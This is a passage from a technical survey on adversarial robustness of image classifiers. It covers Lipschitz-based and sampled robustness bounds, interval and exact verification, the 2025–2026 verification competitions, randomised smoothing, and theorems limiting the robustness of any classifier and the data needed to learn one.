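A constant that holds for all inputs has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, even where no small perturbation of the image can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used only the slopes near the image. They also used the slope of the difference between two scores rather than the slope of the whole list of scores, since only the difference affects the label.

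Let c be the network's label for x, and let B(x, R) be the ball of radius R around x. The label cannot change for any perturbation of size up to

$$\alpha=\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{y\in B(x,R)}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|^*},\;R\right\},$$

where the star marks the dual norm. The proof follows the straight line from x to x + r. Along that line, the lead of class c over class j shrinks no faster than the steepest slope in the ball, so it takes at least the lead divided by that slope to reach zero. The argument applies only inside the ball, so the guarantee cannot exceed R.

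The parabola from the DeepFool example can also illustrate this guarantee. The lead is x₁² − x₂, which equals 2 at the point (1.5, 0.25). The slope at any point is √(4x₁² + 1), so the steepest slope in the ball of radius R is √(4(1.5 + R)² + 1). For R = 0.1 this is 3.35, and 2/3.35 is 0.60, but the guarantee is only 0.1 because the bound on the slope covers only the ball. For R = 1 the steepest slope is 5.10 and the guarantee is 0.39. The guarantee is largest at R = 0.488, where R equals 2 divided by the steepest slope.

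DeepFool found a perturbation of length 0.834 for this point, so the distance to the boundary is between 0.488 and 0.834. The true distance is 0.800. A global constant would give no guarantee, because the slope of x₁² − x₂ grows without limit.

For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the bound equals the exact distance. For a network, even the steepest slope in a ball is hard to calculate, so Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper limit on it for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a smooth version of the ReLU. For a network trained without regularisation, the global guarantee averaged 69% of the local one on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10. It averaged 13% on CIFAR-10 for a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

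The method works for deeper networks in principle, but it has to handle almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows quickly. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore also used the theorem to guide training. They penalised the slopes of the score differences at the training images, which increased both the guaranteed radius and the size of the perturbations their attack needed.

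### Estimating the slope instead of bounding it

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which avoids this computation by sampling. The method measures the slope at many random points around the image, keeps the steepest from each batch, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the whole ball. The score is the lead divided by this estimate. It can be calculated for large networks, but it only estimates a lower bound and may exceed the true distance.

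Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that gradient masking, which can make gradient-based attacks fail, can also make CLEVER overestimate the perturbation needed to change a network's classification. If a network rounds its input, for example, the gradients CLEVER samples do not reflect the jumps in the network's output.

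*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score avoids the vanishing slopes caused by defensive distillation because it uses the values before the softmax, and that sampling many random points is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. According to the paper, layers without a usable slope, such as rounding, still need separate treatment.

The reply leaves a more basic problem, which does not depend on masking. Random sampling can miss the steepest slopes, so the estimated distance can be larger than the true one. Suppose that the lead is 1 − x₁² and that the image has x₁ = 0.5 and 3,071 other values that do not matter. The lead is then 0.75 and the true distance is 0.5. Random points in a ball of radius 1 around the image hardly change x₁, because their distance from the image is spread over all 3,072 directions. Among 10,000 such points, the steepest slope would be about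 1.13, which gives an estimated distance of 0.75/1.13, or 0.66. The statistical correction would have to raise the slope to 1.5 to bring this estimate down to 0.5. The local bound of Hein and Andriushchenko, which uses the true maximum slope, gives 0.41. GeoRobust's verified accuracy has the same weakness as the sampled estimate.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Another way to get a guarantee is to track the whole set of allowed images through the network. Interval bound propagation does this by computing a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value. It suits the l-infinity norm, which limits each pixel to its own interval.

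Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

$$h_1=\max(x_1+x_2,\,0),\qquad h_2=\max(x_1-x_2,\,0),$$

and let h₁ − h₂ be the lead of the correct class over the only other class. At the image (0.6, 0.3), h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.3 and the lead is 0.6.

If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The sum x₁ + x₂ then lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. All these values are positive, so the ReLU does not change them. The lead is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label.

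At ε = 0.2, the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.3, and the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.7. After the ReLU, the difference lies between 0 and 0.7. The calculation now guarantees only that the lead is at least 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so it can't determine whether the lead stays positive.

The label is in fact safe at ε = 0.2. h₁ can equal 0.5 only if x₁ = 0.4, and h₂ can equal 0.7 only if x₁ = 0.8, so no single image can produce both values. Interval bounds do not account for such links between neurons, so for this image they guarantee the label only for ε below 0.15, although the true distance to a label change is 0.3.

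Every layer adds to the excess, so the intervals in an ordinary trained deep network soon become too wide to prove anything. The usual remedy is to include the interval bounds in the training loss, so that training favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. This is practical because calculating the bounds takes little more computation than running the network.

### Exact verification

An exact method either proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label or produces one that does. For a ReLU network, it can do this by treating each neuron's two states separately. In the example at ε = 0.2, h₁ is always active and only h₂ can be on or off:

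- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the lead is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2.
- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, h₂ is zero and the lead is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5.

The lead is positive in both cases, so the label cannot change. Within each case the network is linear, so the lowest lead is easy to find with standard methods. But k undecided neurons can produce 2^k cases, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

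Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to avoid most of this splitting. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for problems with linear constraints, by letting some neurons violate the ReLU rule temporarily. It then repairs them one at a time and splits a neuron into its two states only if the repairs keep failing.

Mixed-integer programming hands the same problem to general optimisation software. Let z be the value entering a ReLU, with lower and upper limits l < 0 < u, and let h be its output. A switch a, which must be 0 or 1, describes the neuron's state:

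$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a).$$

If a is 0, the constraints force h to be 0, and if a is 1, they force h to equal z. The solver searches for the lowest lead over all inputs and all settings of the switches.

Exact verification is unlikely to be fast for every network, however clever the search. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into ReLU networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. The network has a single hidden layer, and a certain output is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all 3-SAT puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can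 be.

This concerns the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found that no exact method had verified networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Even networks of that size were verifiable only after training that limited what they could represent.

### What relaxation gives up

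Conservative methods save time but sometimes return no answer. They replace the exact set of outputs the network can produce under the allowed perturbations with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If every output in the larger set gives the original label, no allowed perturbation can change the label. If some outputs give a different label, the result is inconclusive, because those outputs may not correspond to any real perturbation.

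Interval propagation is the crudest method of this kind. A tighter one lets the switch a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the mixed-integer problem into an ordinary linear one. The four constraints then limit h to a triangle, whose upper edge is the straight line

$$h\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

For h₂ at ε = 0.2, l is −0.1 and u is 0.7, so h₂ is at most 0.875(x₁ − x₂) + 0.0875. The lead is therefore at least 0.125x₁ + 1.875x₂ − 0.0875. This lower bound is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.15.

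| Method | Guaranteed lead at ε = 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.2 | undecided |
| Linear relaxation | 0.15 | label safe |
| Exact | 0.2 | label safe |

The relaxation expresses both neurons in terms of x₁ and x₂, so it keeps the link between them that the intervals lose. Its bound is still 0.05 too loose because the triangle includes outputs that the real neuron never produces. At the lowest point, the true value of h₂ is 0.3, but the triangle allows 0.35.

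Modern verifiers combine the two approaches in a procedure called branch and bound. They first try a relaxation. If it fails, they split one neuron into its two states, which tightens the relaxation in each case, and repeat until they find a proof, find a damaging perturbation, or run out of time.

### The verification competition of 2026

An annual competition tracks the progress of these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems in total, many of them about aircraft, power grids or text rather than images.

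The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94%. It combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write most of the code, came second with 3,108.

Progress is clearest on the oldest verification problems, which concern 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. In the original experiments, verifying a single property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in less than two minutes each.

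Image classifiers remain harder to verify. The winner solved 80% of the problems for CIFAR-100 and 88.5% for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed both sets of problems and removed the easiest ones, so these figures understate what the tool can do on an average image. The winner also proved all 18 properties of a VGG-16 with 138 million parameters, but some allowed changes to only one pixel.

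The software that produces these proofs can make mistakes. The competition awarded 10 points for each correct answer and deducted 150 for each wrong one. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof is easy to detect only when somebody finds a damaging perturbation that the tool had declared impossible. On one set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed a proof for every problem, while no other tool proved more than 123. The α,β-CROWN team had also proposed this set and had removed most of the cases with known damaging perturbations, so the scores cannot show whether ACT's extra proofs are sound. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

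Rounding also makes these guarantees less certain, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds every number and may round differently on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 to keep such differences from deciding the results, but they acknowledge that an input extremely close to the decision boundary can still get a different label on another system.

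### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far analyse the network's layers, which becomes impractical for large ImageNet classifiers. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and changes how it chooses its label. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the label that f gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=k\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

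Let p_A be the probability of the most common label, A, and p_B the probability of the second most common. Two groups had already proved that g is robust within some radius, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that these probabilities guarantee.

Shift the image by a perturbation δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may leave the region that f labels A. The loss is greatest if that region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so that the cloud moves straight toward the edge. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. Even in this worst case, the probability of A after the shift is

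$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. By the same reasoning, the probability of any other label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Label A stays ahead until the two expressions are equal, so g keeps its label for every δ shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. The inverse normal values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A perturbation of this length could change one pixel value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by about 9 steps each on a 0 to 255 scale.

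The flat-boundary formula for Gaussian noise also gives 1.16 for an error rate of 1%. This was an estimate of the original network's distance to the boundary and could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is a guaranteed minimum for the smoothed classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case. If f is linear, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance.

Cohen and colleagues used the method to obtain guarantees for ImageNet. Certified accuracy was 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need stronger noise, which hides more of the picture, and clean accuracy fell from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 57% at 1.0 and 44% at 3.0.

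### Confidence, and which classifier the guarantee covers

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies of the image. To be safe, it uses a lower confidence limit for p_A instead of the observed share, and it can use one minus that limit for p_B.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get label A. At 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least about 0.976, and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 0.99. With 99,000 out of 100,000, the lower bound rises to 0.989 and the radius to 1.15. In either case, there is up to a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample made the radius too large. Unlike CLEVER's uncertainty, this chance of error has a known limit that holds for every network, and more samples can make it as small as one likes.

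Sampling also limits the radius that can be guaranteed. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p_A could still be slightly below 1, so at σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a single run of the base network f could still give the wrong label after a tiny perturbation. A user has to run the smoothed classifier, which applies f to many noisy copies of each image and therefore takes far more computation per prediction. The base network must also be accurate on noisy images, which usually requires training it on them.

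The radius R depends on f only through two probabilities, so the smoothed classifier may well be more robust than R indicates. Proving it would require further knowledge of the network.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

For the l-infinity norm, Ladner and colleagues describe six seven-layer networks that one of the competition's organisers trained to be easy to verify. For the l2 norm, two papers from May 2026 report high figures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* introduces a method called GenEllips, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* introduces one called HyCAS. The table gives the best result from these sources at each radius.

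| Images | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Reported clean accuracy | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | seven-layer CNN |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 35.49% | 57.19% | seven-layer CNN |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | 28.35% | 41.89% | seven-layer CNN, wider |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.25 | 84.5% | 90.14% | GenEllips |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 78.2% | 90.14% | GenEllips |
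| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.75 | 44.3% | 85.4% | HyCAS |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 1.0 | 40.5% | 90.14% | GenEllips |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.5 | 32.7% | 72.3% | HyCAS |

The l2 figures come from the inventors of each method and need independent checking. The GenEllips figures are presumably for l2, since their radii are customary for that norm. The ImageNet figure may not be the highest available. HyCAS beat every method in its own comparison, but the GenEllips paper reports that methods using diffusion models (image generators that can remove noise from a picture) still outperform GenEllips on ImageNet. These methods are also nine to twelve times slower.

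### Why attacks report higher figures

A network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both in one table. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is 73.71%, more than twice the best certified accuracy in the table.

Loose bounds on the certified network explain very little of the difference between 35.49% and 73.71%. The verifier certified 35.49% of the test images and ran out of time on only 1.34%, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most about 37%. The 73.71% comes from a different and much larger network, for which no verifier gives a useful guarantee. Most of the difference therefore comes from making a network verifiable. Training that keeps the bounds narrow also restricts what the network can learn, and the certified network classifies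 only 57% of the unperturbed images correctly.

At 2/255 the verifier's limits matter more. The ordinary seven-layer network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images are undecided. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but a faster verifier is needed to determine whether it is.

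The difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is smaller in the l2 norm. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best accuracy under attack is 84.97%, less than seven points above the certified figure for GenEllips. If the GenEllips figure is correct, the accuracy that can be proved at this radius is close to the best measured under attack.

### One norm, one image

A guarantee in one norm implies only a very weak guarantee in another when the input has many values. An l2 radius of 0.5 on an ImageNet input covers an equal change to every value only if the change is below 0.5/388, or 0.0013, which is a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Conversely, an l-infinity guarantee of 2/255 covers all perturbations only up to an l2 length of 0.008. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing with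 equal Gaussian noise in all directions certifies only l2 balls, and describes work on other noise distributions that give regions of other shapes.

Ordinary changes to a photograph often lie outside all of these regions. Moving one white pixel one place to the right changes the image by 1.41 in l2 norm, more than most of the radii in the table, so a certificate for l2 perturbations gives little protection against a slight tilt of the camera.

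Each certificate also applies to only one image. A certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images estimates the rate for similar images with a standard error of about half a percentage point, but it does not show which new photographs are safe. A user can calculate a certificate for a new photograph without knowing its correct label. That certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same under small perturbations, but the prediction may be wrong, and a confidently misclassified picture can have a large certified radius. Retraining the network, even on the same data, changes its weights, so every certificate has to be recalculated.

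## Theorems about all classifiers and about learning

A theorem about every possible classifier would limit what any training method could achieve, whereas a certificate applies to only one trained network. The limits from 2015 covered only linear and quadratic classifiers. In 2018 researchers began to prove limits that depend on the geometry of the data and hold for classifiers of any form.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

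On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the coordinates of a random point are typically about 1/√d in size. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045, and 95% of the sphere's surface lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever axis defines the poles. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that any set containing a fixed share of the points comes close to almost all the others.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and all its errors sit in a cap around one pole. On a circle, where d is 2, the cap is a short arc and the average point is 1.25 away from it. In 500 dimensions, the cap must extend down to a height of 0.104 above the equator to contain 1% of the surface, so the average point is about 0.104 away.

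No other arrangement of the errors does better, because a cap keeps the average point farther away than any other set of the same size. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, used this fact to limit every classifier at once. If μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

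$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Fewer errors help very slowly. In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the limit, from 0.104 to 0.213.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with two classes, a sphere of radius 1 and a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search that could move only along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

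They then trained 60 networks of three designs, from a small quadratic one to a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million weights. For every network that made enough errors to measure, the average distance from an input to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible at that error rate. On this task, such networks can become more robust only by making fewer errors.

The distances are measured only to misclassified points on the sphere. Pointwise robustness, as defined for images, allows a perturbation in any direction, including into the empty space between the spheres. By that measure, even a perfect classifier with its boundary halfway between the spheres has a robustness of only 0.15.

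### Why a few errors remain

The theorem does not explain why a classifier should make any errors on such an easy task. Checking whether a point's length is above or below 1.15 labels every point correctly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that, after training on a modest amount of data, makes almost no errors, with or without an attack. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. Linking all pairs of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner sphere into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated.

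Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network shows how ordinary training misses such solutions. After a suitable rotation of the axes, its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

and it makes no errors exactly when every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range. With one million, more than 300 fell outside it, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point toward the axes with the worst coefficients.

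Even when training started from a perfect network, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and errors reappeared within about 1,000 steps.

### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs do not lie on a sphere, but image generators can produce realistic pictures from random numbers. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that all images come from such a generator g, which turns a latent vector z, a list of independent normally distributed numbers, into an image g(z). It also assumes that g is smooth. In the simplest version, g has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by a distance s moves the image by at most Ls.

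Take any classifier with K classes, and let pᵢ be the probability of class i. The share of images whose label changes within a distance η is then at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\Phi\big(a_i+\tfrac{\eta}{L}\big)-\Phi(a_i)\Big],\qquad a_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i).$$

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the latent vectors, as the earlier proof did to noisy copies of an image. The vectors outside class i have probability Φ(aᵢ). The set of all vectors within distance s of these, including the vectors outside class i themselves, has probability at least Φ(aᵢ + s). The vectors in class i that lie within s of another class therefore have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + s) − Φ(aᵢ). The generator maps latent vectors at most s apart to images at most Ls apart.

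With ten equally common classes, every aᵢ is 1.28. For s = 1, each of the ten terms is Φ(2.28) − 0.9, or 0.089, so the label changes within a latent distance of 1 for at least 89% of images. If z has 100 components, its typical length is 10, so this distance is 10% of that length. For at least half of the images, the label changes within 0.36, or 3.6%. The limit on robustness is lower with more classes, and a classifier comes closest to it when its boundaries are flat in the latent space, even if they are curved in pixel space.

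The limit in pixels depends on the value of L. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent values on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and another on CIFAR-10. They estimated each generator's smoothness and compared the limits with the perturbations that a search found. The table gives the perturbation size within which at least a quarter of the images change label, as a percentage of the typical length of a latent vector or an image.

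| | Latent change | Image change, generated images only | Image change, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| LeNet | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10: limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

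The limits on robustness are within a factor of about seven of the measurements in the latent space, but in pixels they are far too high to explain the fragility of these networks. The ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 500 times less robust than the limit allows, and adversarial training reduced that gap only by a factor of ten. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of 27.7, and 10% of that norm is 2.8, more than five times the l2 budget in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 test.

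Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers share damaging perturbations. If they disagree on at most a fraction δ of the images and no class is too common, a single perturbation of size η changes both labels for all but a fraction

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}+2\delta$$

of them. This gives a possible reason for transfer between networks. It is a weaker fact than the one in the experiments, though, because it guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, while experimenters found that perturbations computed for one network often fool another.

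The bound also applies to human vision, if one treats a person as a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people withstand small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent values. So the theorem can be read as a limit on classifiers, if one trusts the assumption about the generator more, or as evidence about images, if one trusts the assumption that people are robust more.

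### A bound that covers every possible image

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, considered all possible images of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value, and weighted them equally instead of assuming that a generator produces them. Their theorem applies to any non-empty class that contains at most half of these images.

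The proof links two images if they differ in a single value. In the resulting network of images, any set that is not too large has many neighbours just outside it. Most members of a class are therefore a small number of steps from its edge. For a fraction 1 − r of the class, the label changes within

$$2+n\sqrt{\tfrac{h}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{r}}$$

altered values. In the l2 norm, a distance of

$$\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{2}{r}}+\frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b}$$

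is also enough, and for ordinary images this is smaller than the square root of the first expression, which the theorem gives as an alternative.

The theorem does not cover the perturbations that attacks use, although the title suggests that it does. For 99% of a class of 224 by 224 colour images with eight bits per value, the limits are 633 altered values, or 0.4% of the input, and an l2 distance of 6.3. For CIFAR-10 images the l2 limit is 3.7, more than seven times the 0.5 used in the standard test. The formula gives no useful limit for the l-infinity norm, since it lets a value change all the way from black to white. A classifier could get a perfect score on every test in the RobustBench ranking without contradicting the theorem.

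A theorem about all classifiers cannot improve much on this limit on the number of altered values. Dai and Gifford proved that a classifier that only checks whether an image's total brightness is above the midpoint matches the limit up to a constant factor. This classifier is useless, but a theorem about all classifiers must also hold for it.

To apply the result to people, Dai and Gifford imagined someone who labels images on a screen and leaves meaningless ones unlabelled. Well over half of all possible images are random static, so the theorem covers the class of labelled images. Most of these must therefore become meaningless after some small change. Dai and Gifford connected this with line drawings. An outline needs only about n of the n² pixels, so drawing a parachute over a photograph or static is a small change by pixel count, but people can easily see and recognise the parachute.

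Counting all images equally also makes "most" misleading. Of the pixel patterns that a person would call a parachute, far more are almost certainly so full of static that the parachute is barely recognisable than are clean photographs. These noisy patterns may be why the theorem holds for nearly all images in the class, and it implies nothing about the few that a camera could produce.

### How spread out real images are

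All these proofs require data that spread in a great many directions. If real images gather in a few small regions, the limits may not apply. The term "concentration of measure" is confusing because it describes data that are spread out like the surface of a sphere rather than packed together.

The distribution of inputs can greatly affect their distance from the decision boundary. Suppose two classes on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions have centres in perpendicular directions, and a classifier labels each point by the nearer centre. If the inputs cover the whole sphere evenly, their average distance to the boundary is about 0.036. If every input lies within 0.3 of its own class's centre, the same classifier makes no errors, and every input is at least 0.4 from the boundary.

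The earlier argument about Lipschitz constants applies to packed data in general. If the classes are always at least a fixed distance apart, some classifier makes no errors and withstands every perturbation smaller than half that distance. This classifier may be impossible to learn or compute, but no theorem about all classifiers can rule it out.

Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence that MNIST differs from a sphere, in that the digits vary much more in some directions than in others. A flat cut across one of the most variable directions separates off a region containing 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to that region is 6.59. For an ordinary CNN with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The error rate alone therefore cannot explain the CNN's fragility, because errors confined to a region like the one behind the flat cut would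 be about five times as far away.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for estimating, from a sample of images, the smallest share of all images that can lie near a set containing, say, 1% of them. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value. If that share is 99%, every classifier with a 1% error rate is fragile. A small share would mean that a 1% error rate does not by itself rule out a robust classifier.

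Their results supported the reply. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) summarises them as showing a large gap between the limit that concentration implies and the robustness that adversarial training achieves, so concentration explains only a small part of the fragility of existing classifiers. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), a later estimator gave even higher limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and these widened the gap.

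The gap does not prove that a classifier can reach the higher figure. The measurement ignores which images belong to which class, so the most isolated set of images may have nothing to do with the errors a classifier would make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* therefore argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels.

### Training data

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require many more training examples than accuracy does. Their main model has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input value is either +y or −y plus a lot of Gaussian noise. The learner has to discover which sign applies to each value.

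Suppose that each input has 10,000 values and that the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single training example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise nearly cancels over 10,000 values, so the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can shift the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which the noise doesn't cancel. This shift is about 20,300, while the correct class leads by only 10,000 on average, so the attack almost always succeeds. If the learner averages nine examples, the noise in the weights is a third as large, the attack shifts the score by 7,800, and robust accuracy is about 99%.

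Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs extra training examples to be robust in this model. When one example is enough for accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem covers one family of distributions and the l-infinity norm. They also found that the need for extra examples depends on the data. In a second model, with binary inputs, a nonlinear step that rounds each value back to its original level removes this need.

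### Optimal rates for robust learning

Two papers from 2026 qualify the view that robust learning always needs more data. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework for proving guarantees that hold for every data distribution. The VC dimension V measures the size of a family of classifiers as the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs, V is d + 1.

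If some classifier in the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{t}$$

to bring the error rate below t with probability 1 − δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that the same number, up to a constant factor, is enough for robust error, whatever the set of allowed perturbations. The family must contain a classifier with no robust errors. Without that assumption, t² replaces t in the formula, and the match with ordinary learning still holds. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had obtained the first result slightly earlier by another route. The best previous bound, from 2019, grew exponentially with V.

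That earlier work had also shown that adversarial training can fail no matter how many examples it gets, even in an ideal version that finds the classifier in the family with the fewest robust errors on the training set. For one family with V = 1, every method that returns a member of the family fails. The new methods instead train many classifiers on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

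Voting helps because an attacker has to fool more than half of the classifiers with the same perturbation. Suppose 101 classifiers each have one perturbation that fools them for every image, and these perturbations are all different. Each classifier alone has a robust accuracy of zero, but the majority vote is always right.

The same perturbation often fools several real networks, so a proof has to limit how often this happens. Hanneke and Shaeiri do this by counting. They take m examples and train a separate classifier on each subset. For each example, the classifiers trained without it then vote on perturbed versions of it. A classifier trained on an example never fails on it, because it fits its training examples under every allowed perturbation. A classifier that fails on r given examples must therefore have been trained without all r, which is true of at most one subset in 2^r. The VC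 dimension V limits how many different sets of examples the classifiers can fail on, so few classifiers can fail on many examples. It follows that the vote fails on at most 60V of the m examples.

The result is consistent with that of Schmidt and colleagues. For linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs, the PAC guarantee requires more than 10,000 examples with or without an attacker, because it covers the worst possible distribution. The example above needed only one example without an attacker and nine with one. Robustness adds little to the number of examples needed in the worst case, but it can multiply the number needed for an easier distribution.

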